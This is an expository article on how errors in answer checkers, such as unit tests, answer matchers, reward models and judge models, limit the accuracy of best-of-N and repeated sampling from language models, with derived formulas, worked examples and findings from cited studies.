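# How errors in an answer checker affect best-of-N and repeated sampling

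## Sampling many answers and letting a checker choose

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model that gets the same question twice may give one right answer and one wrong one. Repeated sampling takes advantage of this by drawing many answers to one question from a language model, called the generator. A second component, called the verifier or checker, labels or scores each answer so that the system can return a good one. The verifier may be a set of tests, a program that compares answers with an answer key, or another language model. If the system draws N answers and returns the one with the highest score, the procedure is called best-of-N. Almost every verifier accepts some wrong answers and rejects some right ones, and those errors limit how much the user benefits from extra sampling.

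Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) set the pattern for this method in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They trained a GPT-3 model on grade-school word problems, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and marked each one right or wrong by its final number alone. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the mark. At test time they sampled 100 solutions to each new problem and returned the one the verifier scored highest. A 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Accuracy rose up to about 400 samples per problem and then began to fall. They attributed the fall to larger searches finding more wrong solutions that fool the verifier.

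According to the short history in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026), large-scale sampling and filtering of programs followed in 2022, and majority voting over sampled answers in 2023. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) then took plain repeated sampling much further, drawing up to 10,000 independent answers per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from GitHub, an open model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and produced at least one passing fix for 56% with 250 attempts each.

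### Coverage and the answer that comes back

Suppose a model has probability p of answering a given question correctly on each try. Call p the solve rate. The chance that at least one of N independent answers is correct is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

At a solve rate of 10%, coverage is 65% with ten tries and 99.5% with fifty. Papers on code generation call coverage pass@N or pass@k. Researchers usually estimate it by drawing n answers, counting the m correct ones, and calculating the probability that k answers picked at random from the n include at least one correct answer. That probability is 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things from a. With 3 correct answers out of 10, a random pair includes a correct one with probability 1 − 21/45, or 53%.

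Coverage counts a problem as solved if any of the sampled answers is correct. Users receive only one answer, as Emadi (2026) points out in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, so what matters to them is how often that answer is correct.

Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, can be much higher than the accuracy of the answers finally chosen. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, to each of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. Coverage was 82.9% at 100 samples and 98.44%, or 126 of the 128 problems, at 10,000. They also tried three ways of picking a final answer without the answer key, and the one that gained most from the hundredfold increase in samples went from 40.50% to 41.41% accuracy. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reused the same samples and reported accuracy near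 43% for majority voting, with coverage of 98%. On more than half the problems, the model had produced a correct answer but the system returned a wrong one. Brown and colleagues found many problems where only about 1% of the samples were correct, and a majority vote cannot select an answer that rare.

Those figures come from older, weaker models. Current models succeed more often on a single attempt and leave a smaller gap, but it has not closed. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) took five attempts per task from GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of work in a command-line shell. A single attempt succeeded 83.1% of the time, coverage was 92.1%, and the attempt their verifier chose succeeded 86.5% of the time, a little over a third of the available gain. The same method captured a larger share in NVIDIA's report on *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), where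 the model judged its own attempts. On 400 problems from the web-research benchmark BrowseComp, choosing among three attempts raised accuracy from 71.5% to 79.8%, about 70% of the available gain. On *CWE-bench* (2026), a set of defensive security tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeds in 67.1% of single attempts and covers 79.2% of tasks in four, a gap of about twelve points that a system can capture only if it can tell which attempt worked.

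### Kinds of verifier

| Kind | Example | How it decides | A typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Lean 4 | Checks each step of a formal proof | Runs out of time on a valid proof |
| Unit tests | The tests supplied with a coding benchmark | Runs the program on chosen inputs | Passes a program that fails on an untested input |
| Answer matcher | Math-Verify | Compares the final answer with a reference answer | Misses a correct answer in an unusual form |
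| Reward model | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Outputs a score learned from training data | Scores a confident wrong solution highly |
| Judge model | Gemini 2.5 Flash with a grading prompt | Reads the answer and grades it | Overlooks a missing step |

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, class proof checkers as oracles, because any proof that passes is valid, and class unit tests and judge models as imperfect. Unit tests miss edge cases, and checkers for mathematics often recognise only some of the valid responses (*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, 2025). Judge models have improved a great deal, but in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) even the best one fell 10.6 points short of perfect when judging coding agents' work.

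An answer matcher needs an answer key, so it can grade a benchmark or label training data but cannot check answers to a question nobody has answered yet. Unit tests have a milder version of this problem, because somebody has to write them, and if none come with the task, the model must write its own. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) separates two ways this can go wrong: the tests may not distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones, or they may do so but the selection rule may make poor use of the results.

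Checkers of the same kind can also differ in strength. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) compares a series of verifiers on the same programming problems. They range from one that accepts everything, through artificial ones that reject roughly 25%, 50% and 75% of wrong programs, to the benchmark's public tests, its private tests, and both sets together.

### Four outcomes and three rates

An answer is correct or wrong, and the verifier accepts or rejects it. Take 1,000 answers to a question with a solve rate of 30%, and a verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones:

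| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 270 (true positives) | 30 (false negatives) | 300 |
| Wrong | 140 (false positives) | 560 (true negatives) | 700 |

The true positive rate, t, is the probability that the verifier accepts a correct answer: 270/300, or 90%. The false negative rate is the rest, 1 − t. The false positive rate, f, is the probability that it accepts a wrong answer: 140/700, or 20%. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct: 270/410, or 66%. In symbols,

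precision = tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

So a verifier that accepts only one in five wrong answers still leaves a third of the accepted answers wrong. Precision also depends on the generator. If the solve rate falls to 5% with the same verifier, precision drops to 19% because there are many more wrong answers to let through. Precision caps the accuracy of accept/reject selection, however many answers the system draws.

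"False positive rate" has two meanings in this literature. Iyengar uses it for f, the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Stroebl and colleagues use it in their plots for the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is 1 minus precision. (In their appendix, they call t "completeness" and 1 − f "soundness".) The two quantities can move in opposite directions. Stroebl and colleagues find that weaker models produce false positives more often, while Iyengar finds that the false positive rate rises with the model's ability and presents this as a replication of their result.

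Both findings can be true. Suppose the tests pass every correct answer, p is the share of a model's answers that are correct, and f is the share of its wrong answers that pass. If a weak model has p = 0.1 and f = 0.05, 31% of its accepted answers are wrong. If a strong model has p = 0.9 and f = 0.3, only 3% are. The strong model's wrong answers pass six times as often, but it produces very few of them.

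Papers also use other denominators, so it is safer to check what any such figure is a fraction of. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) reports a "false acceptance rate" and, separately, the share of all questions that ended with a wrong accepted answer. Brown and colleagues use "precision" loosely, to mean how well a system can pick out correct samples.

### Selection rules

Suppose a system draws five answers to a question whose correct answer is 15, and the verifier accepts anything that scores 0.5 or more.

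| Draw | Answer | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.4 | rejected |
| 2 | 15 | 0.7 | accepted |
| 3 | 12 | 0.6 | accepted |
| 4 | 12 | 0.3 | rejected |
| 5 | 18 | 0.9 | accepted |

Returning the first accepted answer, which is rejection sampling, gives 15 and needs only two draws. Choosing at random among the accepted answers gives 15 one time in three. Taking the highest score gives 18. A majority vote, also known as self-consistency, does not use the verifier and gives 12. A weighted vote, which adds up the scores for each distinct answer, also gives 12 (a total of 1.3, against 0.9 and 0.7 for the other two answers).

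First-accepted beat random-among-accepted by luck. If the draws are independent, the order in which accepted answers appear is unrelated to whether they are correct, so the two rules are equally likely to be right on any one question, given the same maximum number of draws. First-accepted takes less computation because it can stop before reaching that maximum. The highest-score rule differs from both because it needs the verifier to rank answers, and a verifier can rank well but have a badly placed threshold, or the reverse. Emadi calls a component that picks one answer from several a selector, and one that accepts or rejects answers individually a checker. Voting requires final answers that the system can compare for equality, so it suits numbers but mostly doesn't work for essays.

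The rule for choosing an answer matters even when the candidates and the verifier stay the same. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, drew answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model to the problems of AIME 2025, a hard high-school mathematics competition, and trained a small reward model as the verifier to score them. A single answer was right 51.9% of the time. With 32 answers, picking the one with the highest score raised accuracy to 60.8%, a plain majority vote to 66.6%, and a vote weighted by the verifier's scores to 68.8%.

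### Errors drawn afresh and errors fixed by the answer

In the five-draw example, the verifier accepted the answer 12 once and rejected it twice. The working may have been more convincing in the accepted draw than in the other two. Or the verdicts may just be noisy, and running the verifier again might change them.

Theoretical work often assumes that a verifier's errors are purely random. *T1* (2025), for instance, analyses a toy verifier that judges each answer correctly with a fixed probability. Real verifiers sometimes behave this way. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems have flaky tests, which can pass and fail the same code on different runs. Two of the problems involve Python sets, which have no fixed order, so a fix that doesn't impose an order passes only on some runs.

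Other errors depend on the content of the answer. In one HumanEval task, the program must return the positive numbers in a list. Stroebl and colleagues show a program that also rounds every number down to an integer. The original tests contain only integers, so this program passes every time. A checker can also reject a correct answer every time. In CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, some tasks have several valid outputs but the tests accept only one. Brown and colleagues ran the dataset's own correct solutions through its tests and found failures on 35 of 122 problems.

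Repeating a check helps only with errors that vary from one check to the next. Suppose a verifier has a false positive rate of f = 0.2 and the majority of three checks decides. If each check errs independently, the false positive rate falls to about 10%. If the answer's content determines the verdict, the rate stays at 20%. Kwok and colleagues similarly note that averaging repeated evaluations reduces their variance but not their bias. Judge models fall between these two cases, and several judges often make the same mistake.

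The distinction doesn't change the arithmetic for a new draw on the same question, which still has one probability of being correct and accepted and another of being wrong and accepted. But fixed errors can make f vary widely between questions. If a model keeps making the same mistake on a problem and the tests miss it, f for that problem is close to 1, whatever the benchmark average.

### What the system does with the label

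The most obvious use of the checker's label is to decide which answer to keep. A false positive gives the user a wrong answer, and a false negative discards a right one.

The label can also decide when to stop. Once a system has an accepted answer, it can use its remaining budget on other questions. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) uses one score to decide both when to stop and which candidate to choose. It scores a coding agent's first proposed action and lets the agent go ahead if the score is high. Otherwise, the agent proposes alternatives and executes the one with the highest score. If the first action gets a high score it doesn't deserve, the agent never proposes the better alternative.

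If the verifier rejects every answer, the system needs a fallback rule: return nothing, return one of the rejected answers anyway, or take a vote. This matters most when there are few candidates. Iyengar describes a case on SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per task, where filtering with a judge model cut the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%. The filter rejected correct patches, and there was no second attempt to use instead.

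Finally, an accepted answer can serve as a demonstration, meaning a solved example in the prompt for another question. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) describes a system that first samples a few answers to every question and sets aside each question that gets a correct one. It then returns to the unsolved questions and adds the solutions of similar, solved questions to their prompts. The experiments used the answer key as the checker and measured success by coverage. If an ordinary verifier replaced the answer key and accepted a wrong answer, the system would stop working on that question, return the wrong answer as final, and use it as a worked example in the prompts for the most similar unsolved questions.

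## How accept and reject errors set the final accuracy

Take a single question and hold three numbers fixed: the solve rate p, the true positive rate t and the false positive rate f. Every draw then ends in one of three ways. The answer is correct and the verifier accepts it, with probability a = tp. The answer is wrong and the verifier accepts it anyway, with probability f(1 − p). Or the verifier rejects the answer. The chance that the verifier accepts a draw, right or wrong, is

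s = a + f(1 − p).

### The success formula

Suppose the system samples up to N independent answers, returns the first one the verifier accepts, and returns nothing if the verifier rejects them all. An empty result counts as a failure here, although some systems return a rejected answer instead.

For the system to return a correct answer on draw k, the verifier must reject the first k − 1 answers and then accept a correct one. That happens with probability (1 − s)^(k − 1) × a. Adding these probabilities from k = 1 to k = N gives

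success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor, a/s, is the verifier's precision, the probability that an accepted answer is correct. The second is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one of the N answers. Drawing more answers raises only the second factor, which approaches 1 as N grows, so the success rate approaches a/s but can't exceed it.

Iyengar proves the same formula for a system that draws all N answers and picks at random among the accepted ones.

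In the earlier example, a verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.2 checks answers to a question with a solve rate of 30%, so a = 0.27, s = 0.41 and the precision is 66%.

| Draws | Coverage | Chance that the verifier accepts something | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 41% | 27% |
| 2 | 51% | 65% | 43% |
| 4 | 76% | 88% | 58% |
| 8 | 94% | 99% | 65% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 66% |

After eight draws, at least one answer is almost certainly correct, but the system still returns a wrong answer or none in 35% of cases.

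Stopping at the first acceptance loses no accuracy and takes (1 − (1 − s)^N)/s draws on average. In this example, the average is 2.4 draws with a limit of 16. Without a limit, the average is 1/s, as Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *ROC-n-reroll*. They also note that the draws are hard to run in parallel, because whether to draw again depends on the previous verdict.

Iyengar tested early stopping on CodeContests in a simulation built from measured solve rates and error rates. Stopping each task at its first acceptance gave a success rate within a quarter of a percentage point of that from using the whole budget, and it saved 5% of the smallest budget and 25% of the largest. The savings were modest because no model ever solved most of the tasks and the tests rarely accepted a wrong program, so many tasks used their full budget.

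The formula requires independent draws. If a model keeps producing near-copies of one answer, N draws carry less information than N independent ones, and Iyengar warns that this could bias predictions at large N. The formula's predictions were still fairly accurate on real data. Iyengar fitted it to between 8 and 64 samples per task on CodeContests, using the public tests as the verifier, and predicted success for up to 8,192 samples. Averaged over those sample sizes, the error was 2.1 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for a power law fitted to the same samples. With a simulated verifier that accepted some wrong answers, and 32 samples per task, the formula's error was 1.9 points. The power law's was 7.6, because it kept predicting growth after success had levelled off.

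### False negatives cost samples, false positives cap accuracy

Two flawed verifiers, one strict and one lenient, check answers to a question with a solve rate of 20%. The strict one never accepts a wrong answer but rejects half of the correct ones (t = 0.5, f = 0). The lenient one accepts every correct answer and 10% of the wrong ones (t = 1, f = 0.1).

| Draws | Perfect verifier | Strict verifier | Lenient verifier |
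|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 4 | 59% | 34% | 52% |
| 8 | 83% | 57% | 66% |
| 16 | 97% | 81% | 71% |
| 64 | 100% | 99.9% | 71% |

The lenient verifier has the higher success rate for up to 11 draws. From the twelfth draw on, the strict verifier has the higher rate, which approaches 100% as draws increase, while the lenient verifier's rate levels off at 71%.

When f = 0, the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − tp)^N, which is the coverage of a perfectly checked model with solve rate tp. Rejecting half of the correct answers therefore has the same effect as halving the solve rate. Reaching 90% success takes 11 draws with the perfect verifier and 22 with the strict one. Stroebl and colleagues also point out that a system can make up for false negatives by drawing until the verifier accepts a correct answer, but more draws cannot separate accepted wrong answers from accepted right ones.

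The ceiling is easier to study as odds:

odds that an accepted answer is correct = p/(1 − p) × t/f.

Accepting an answer multiplies the odds that it is correct by t/f, where t is the fraction of correct answers the verifier accepts and f is the fraction of wrong answers it accepts. At a solve rate of 20%, the starting odds are 1 to 4, so a precision of 95% (odds of 19 to 1) requires t/f = 76. A verifier that accepts every correct answer must therefore accept no more than about 1.3% of the wrong ones. At a solve rate of 1%, the limit for the same precision falls to 0.05%.

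False negatives also lower t/f, so the rule that they only increase the number of samples needed is exact only when f = 0. If the lenient verifier also began to reject half of the correct answers, its ceiling would fall from 71% to 56%, the same drop that doubling its false positive rate would cause. But the effect is slight when f is small and t is fairly high. At f = 0.02, lowering t from 0.98 to 0.90 reduces t/f from 49 to 45, while raising f from 0.02 to 0.08 with t at 0.98 cuts the ratio to about a quarter.

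In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) simulated such errors on real samples from Llama-3.1-8B. Their system tried every problem once, dropped those with an accepted answer, and repeated this with the rest. They counted a problem as solved only if the accepted answer was correct. The budgets below are averages per problem on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks.

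| False positive rate | False negative rate | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 63.7% | 84.7% | 88.4% |
| 2% | 2% | 62.3% | 83.5% | 86.8% |
| 2% | 10% | 57.3% | 83.1% | 86.5% |
| 8% | 8% | 58.9% | 81.1% | 81.5% |

Raising the false negative rate from 2% to 10% lowered accuracy by five points at the smallest sampling budget and by 0.3 points at the largest. With false positive and false negative rates both at 8%, final accuracy was about five points lower than with 2% false positives and 10% false negatives. These figures average over easy and hard problems, which have different accuracy ceilings, but the pattern is the same as for a single question.

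In their data, too, the better verifier depended on the number of attempts. On 500 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, a verifier with 25% false positives and 5% false negatives gave 44.2% accuracy at an average of one attempt per question, while one with 8% false positives and 15% false negatives gave 39.5%. At five attempts per question, the first had levelled off at 63.1% and the second had reached 75.0%.

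#### When false negatives do more damage

With few draws, false negatives can be the bigger problem. At N = 1, the probability of success is tp, and the false positive rate has no effect because a wrong answer and an empty result both count as failures. A system that can make only a few attempts per question may therefore do better with the lenient verifier. An application where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer would need a different score.

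The true positive rate can also be close to zero on a particular question even if its average is high. Suppose an answer matcher accepts "1/2" but not "0.5", and the model writes "0.5" in 99 of every 100 correct answers. Then t = 0.01 on that question. With a solve rate of 20% and no false positives, the system needs about 1,150 draws for a 90% chance of accepting a correct answer. If the matcher also accepts 1% of wrong answers, t equals f, and an accepted answer is no more likely to be correct than a random draw. If f is larger than t, an accepted answer is less likely to be correct than a random draw.

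If the verifier rejects every correct answer, t and the success rate are both zero at any sampling budget. Stroebl and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but say it is unclear whether it happens in practice. Something close to this occurred in their own data. They removed 28 tasks from MBPP+, a set of basic programming problems with extended tests, because every model solution that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. The main cause was a comparison function that raised errors on very large numbers. The study used the extended tests as its answer key, but a system that used them as its verifier would have rejected the correct programs no matter how many samples it drew.

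A long run of rejections can mean either that the model almost never solves the question or that the verifier almost never recognises a solution, since both make tp small. Someone has to inspect the rejected answers to tell the two apart.

### What false positives can cost at a small budget

Iyengar gives a simple limit on the damage. Compare the verifier with an otherwise identical one that accepts no wrong answers. The loss from false positives satisfies

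(1 − (1 − tp)^N) − success ≤ N × f × (1 − p) ≤ N × f.

To prove this, suppose both verifiers check the same N answers and agree on every correct one. The two systems can then return different answers only if the flawed verifier accepts at least one wrong answer. This happens on each draw with probability f(1 − p), so the probability that it happens at least once in N draws is at most Nf(1 − p).

If the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers (f = 0.01), false positives lower accuracy by at most four percentage points over four draws. The actual loss is usually smaller, because a correct answer is often accepted first or picked at random from the accepted answers. It is 0.7 points when 20% of draws are correct (p = 0.2) and the checker accepts every correct answer (t = 1). With the same p and t but f = 0.1 and 16 draws, the actual loss is 26 points, and the bound is useless because it exceeds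 100%.

Below about 1/f draws, the bound gives some protection against false positives, and well below that number they have almost no effect. So a pilot run with a few draws per question can look excellent even when the accuracy ceiling is low.

How fast success approaches the ceiling also depends on f. The remaining gap is (a/s)(1 − s)^N, so each draw multiplies it by 1 − s. Because s is a weighted average of t and f, it can't be smaller than the lower of the two. A verifier with t = 1 and f = 0.1 therefore has at least a 99% chance of accepting something within 50 draws, even if the model rarely solves the question. With f = 0.001, success on such a question may still be rising after a thousand draws.

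### Fewer false positives always help, other things equal

*T1* contains a theorem about this in a deliberately simple setting. The generator gives a correct answer half of the time. The verifier accepts correct answers with probability t and rejects wrong ones with probability 1 − f, and does better than chance on both. The system picks at random among the accepted answers, or among all N if the verifier rejects everything. Its accuracy is

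t/(t + f) × (1 − x^N) + (1 − t)/(2 − t − f) × x^N, where x = (2 − t − f)/2.

The first term is the success formula at p = 1/2, and the second comes from the random fallback. By the theorem, lowering f while t stays the same strictly raises accuracy for any N of at least 2. With t = 0.9 and N = 4, cutting f from 0.2 to 0.1 raises accuracy from 79% to 85%. At N = 1 the system returns its only answer whatever the checker's verdict, so accuracy stays at 50%.

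The solve rate doesn't have to be one half. For any p between 0 and 1, write x = 1 − s for the chance of a rejection. The accuracy with the same fallback is

a × (1 + x + x² + … + x^(N − 1)) + (p − a) × x^(N − 1).

The false positive rate f appears only inside x. Lowering f raises x, which raises accuracy because neither a nor p − a can be negative. A verifier with fewer false positives stops less often at a wrong answer, so more later draws can produce a correct one.

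*T1* uses the theorem to support a filter. A small language model writes code to check the calculations in each answer, the system discards the answers that fail, and a reward model scores the rest. Such a filter lowers f, but it can also reject correct answers, a possibility the theorem excludes by holding t fixed. The paper lists this risk among its limitations and reports that the filter reduced accuracy on geometry problems but helped in algebra and number theory.

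The success formula quantifies this tradeoff. Suppose a filter passes 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and its errors are independent of the verifier's. Adding it to the lenient verifier lowers t from 1 to 0.8 and f from 0.1 to 0.03. At p = 0.2, success falls from 52% to 48% with four draws but rises from 71% to 84% with sixteen. As the number of draws grows, success approaches 87% with the filter and 71% without it. A filter raises this limit whenever it passes a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones, but the system needs enough draws to benefit.

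### Can a weak model catch up by resampling?

Stroebl and colleagues apply the ceiling to the popular hope that a cheap, weak model could match an expensive, strong one given enough attempts. Suppose the strong model answers once, without a verifier, and is right with probability q. The weak model samples until the verifier accepts an answer, so its accuracy can't exceed its precision, the fraction of its accepted answers that are correct. If q is higher than that precision, the weak model can't match the strong one, however many attempts it gets.

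The odds formula implies that when the verifier accepts every correct answer, the weak model can overtake only if the false positive rate f is below p/(1 − p) × (1 − q)/q.

| Weak model's solve rate | Strong model right 60% of the time | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.4% | 1.2% | 0.11% |
| 30% | 28.6% | 4.8% | 0.43% |
| 50% | 66.7% | 11.1% | 1.0% |

A weak model with a 30% solve rate can match a model with a 60% solve rate even if the verifier accepts a quarter of the weak model's wrong answers. To match a 99% model, it needs a verifier that accepts fewer than one in 200. As strong models approach perfect scores on a task, fewer weak models can match them with the same verifier.

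The number of draws needed to match a strong model also rises steeply as that model's accuracy approaches the ceiling. With the lenient verifier at p = 0.2, matching a model that is right 60% of the time takes 6 draws, and matching one that is right 70% of the time takes 12. No number of draws is enough to match one that is right 72% of the time.

Stroebl and colleagues tested whether real models fall on the wrong side of this line, using the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as the verifier and the extended tests as the answer key. They drew at least 200 samples per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. Models with higher single-attempt accuracy also had a higher share of correct programs among those accepted, and the relationship was nearly linear across model families. Several weaker models were less accurate on their accepted programs than GPT-4o was on a single unchecked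 attempt.

Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. Precision was below 90% on 70 of 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP+ tasks, and the relationship was steeper on those tasks alone. The limit is uncertain for tasks where no sample passed. For Command Light, a small model from Cohere, a substantial share of the HumanEval+ tasks had no passing program even after 1,000 samples each. The researchers therefore added an upper bound that treats every future accepted program on those tasks as correct, and a lower bound that treats every one as wrong.

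The inequality follows from arithmetic, but whether it rules out a particular weak model depends on how that model samples and how the system checks its answers. The experiments held several of these choices fixed.

#### A better verifier for the weak model

Stroebl and colleagues used the same verifier for every model in their experiments. It had no false negatives, partly because they dropped 14 HumanEval+ tasks and 29 MBPP+ tasks on which some programs passed the extended tests but failed the original ones. They report that dropping these tasks made no significant difference to the results. They expect that tests written by a language model would reject more correct programs and could widen the gap between weak and strong models, but they didn't test this.

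A weak model can use a strong verifier, and if f is zero, accuracy has no ceiling below 100%. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, paired with a perfect verifier, can match Llama 3.1 70B and even GPT-4o on the mathematics benchmarks MATH500 and MiniF2F. A proof checker can serve as the perfect verifier for MiniF2F, whose problems are formal statements. On MATH500, a perfect verifier needs the answer key, so that result shows how often the samples contain a correct answer rather than the accuracy a user could get.

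*T1* reports a result obtained without an answer key at test time. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model, using the calculation filter and a small trained reward model, scored higher on MATH500 than an 8-billion-parameter model that answered once. The precision formula doesn't apply directly because a weighted vote selected the answers, but the result shows how much a weak model can gain from better checking. It is consistent with the conclusion of Stroebl and colleagues, which depends on the verifier leaving the weak model's precision below the strong model's accuracy.

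A strong model can also resample. If t and f are the same for both models, the one with the higher solve rate has the higher ceiling. But the higher false positive rates that Iyengar found for stronger models could in principle give the weaker model the higher ceiling. For example, a strong model with p = 0.6 and f = 0.3 has a ceiling of 83%, while a weaker one with p = 0.4 and f = 0.05 has a ceiling of 93%. The general trend on HumanEval+ and MBPP+ is the opposite.

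#### Revising answers instead of redrawing them

The formula also assumes that the generator's solve rate stays the same after a rejection. A system could instead show the model its rejected answer and ask for a revision, so that the solve rate changes from one attempt to the next. The accuracy of the accepted answers is then a weighted average of the precision at each attempt. Revision can raise the ceiling only if later attempts have higher precision than the first. It cannot correct a wrong answer that the verifier has accepted, because the system stops once an answer is accepted.

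Meir and colleagues tested a simple form of revision on the grade-school word problems of GSM8K, using the answer key as the checker. They included each wrong answer in the next prompt and labeled it as wrong, up to five times per problem. With Llama-3.3-70B and an average budget of one attempt per problem, revision solved 39.9% of the problems, compared with 25.1% for a system that kept sampling new answers to each problem until one was correct. With Llama-3.1-8B, revision solved 32.1% and repeated sampling solved 33.6%.

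Some of the larger model's gain probably came from the limit of five, which stopped the system from using its whole budget on one hopeless problem. A cleaner comparison gives each unsolved problem one attempt per round, with and without feedback. At an average of two attempts per problem, adding feedback took the 70B model from 97.0% to 97.5% and the 8B model from 98.2% to 94.2%. This feedback was minimal, and an error message from a failed test would give a model more information. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that revision mainly helps weak models.

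Checking each step as the model writes it can help more than checking only finished answers. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that drawing more candidates raises the chance that a useful one appears but does not help a selector identify it. The paper then analyses a verifier that accepts every sound intermediate step and rejects each unsound one with probability at least 1 − ν, so ν is the maximum false positive rate per step.

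Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, so that 11% of whole solutions are correct. A verifier that sees only finished solutions and has f = 0.01 gives a precision of 92% and needs 8.6 complete solutions on average. A verifier that checks each step with ν = 0.01, and makes the model redraw rejected steps, gives a final accuracy of 97.5% and takes about as much work as generating 1.25 solutions. However, it is hard to find a verifier that reliable for unfinished work. The paper notes that a test of the completed output may provide no information about the steps.

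#### Changing what the model samples

Stroebl and colleagues sampled every model at a fixed temperature of 0.8 for their main results and didn't test methods that make the samples more varied. A different prompt or temperature can change the solve rate, which mistakes the model makes, and how often the verifier misses them. Such a change raises the ceiling on a given question only if it raises p/(1 − p) × t/f. More varied sampling could therefore find more correct answers and still lower the precision if the new wrong answers are harder to catch.

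Drawing from two weak models doesn't remove the limit on accuracy for a single question. If the system picks one of the models at random for each draw, the limit lies between the two models' precisions, closer to that of the model whose answers the verifier accepts more often. The two models can still solve more questions together than either does alone, when one succeeds on questions where the other fails.

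## What is returned when no answer is accepted

The success formula counts an empty result as a failure. The verifier rejects all N answers with probability (1 − s)^N, which is large when N is small or the verifier is strict. Drawing many samples does not always prevent an empty result. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a system that can draw millions of programs per problem, yet on about 10% of problems, none of its programs passed even the example tests in the problem statement.

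### Fallback rules in use

Some systems return nothing. *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano et al., 2025) describes a system that repairs bugs in Google's code. Tests and a judge model check each patch, and a human reviewer sees only the patches that pass. If none pass, the reviewer sees nothing and an engineer still has to fix the bug.

Systems built for benchmarks usually submit something, because an empty submission cannot score. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) samples 40 patches per bug and keeps those that break the fewest existing tests. Of these, it keeps only the patches that pass a new test, written by a language model to reproduce the reported bug. If no patch passes the new test, the system ignores that test. It then chooses among the remaining patches by majority vote.

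That fallback matters because many of the new tests are wrong. The model wrote a test that reproduced the bug in 213 of 300 cases, but the developers' own fix passed only 94 of those tests.

Voting is common in other repair systems. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) surveys them and describes one in which an agent checks the patch that won the vote. If the agent cannot determine whether the patch is correct, the system removes duplicate patches and selects again.

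A judge that picks one of several candidates can also fail to name a valid choice. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) compares two fallbacks for that case, with three candidates per problem. Taking the first non-blank candidate scored 437 out of 500 and choosing by the public example tests scored 440, a difference too small to favour either rule.

Systems that revise their answers tend to return the last version. *S* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tests a baseline in which a model writes one program and revises it for up to two rounds, stopping early if the program passes the public tests. The baseline returns the final version even if it still fails.

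### What returning a rejected answer adds

A draw is correct but rejected with probability p(1 − t), and the verifier rejects a draw of any kind with probability 1 − s. The chance that a rejected answer is correct is therefore

q = p(1 − t)/(1 − s).

If the system returns one of its rejected answers whenever the verifier accepts none, the success rate becomes

success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N) + (1 − s)^N × q.

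This formula is the random-fallback accuracy from the discussion of *T1*, rewritten so that the second term is the accuracy the fallback adds. At N = 1 it gives tp + p(1 − t) = p.

The term can be large or negligible. The table compares a strict verifier on a fairly easy question (p = 0.6, t = 0.3, f = 0.02) with a more balanced verifier on a harder one (p = 0.2, t = 0.9, f = 0.1).

| Draws | Strict, returns nothing | Strict, returns a rejected answer | Balanced, returns nothing | Balanced, returns a rejected answer |
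|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 60% | 18% | 20% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% | 31% | 33% |
| 4 | 54% | 77% | 48% | 49% |
| 8 | 78% | 87% | 63% | 63% |
| 16 | 92% | 94% | 69% | 69% |

A system that draws four answers and returns nothing when the strict verifier rejects all four is right 54% of the time, which is worse than drawing one answer and not checking it. The verifier rejects all four in 43% of cases, and a rejected answer still has a 52% chance of being correct, so returning one instead of nothing raises accuracy by 22 percentage points.

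The balanced verifier rejects all four answers in 30% of cases. Only 2.7% of its rejected answers are correct, so returning one as a fallback adds less than one percentage point to accuracy.

The odds that a rejected answer is correct are p/(1 − p) × (1 − t)/(1 − f). When f is small, the last factor is close to 1 − t, so a fallback mostly recovers correct answers that the verifier rejected. It helps most when the model often answers the question correctly and the verifier rejects many of those correct answers.

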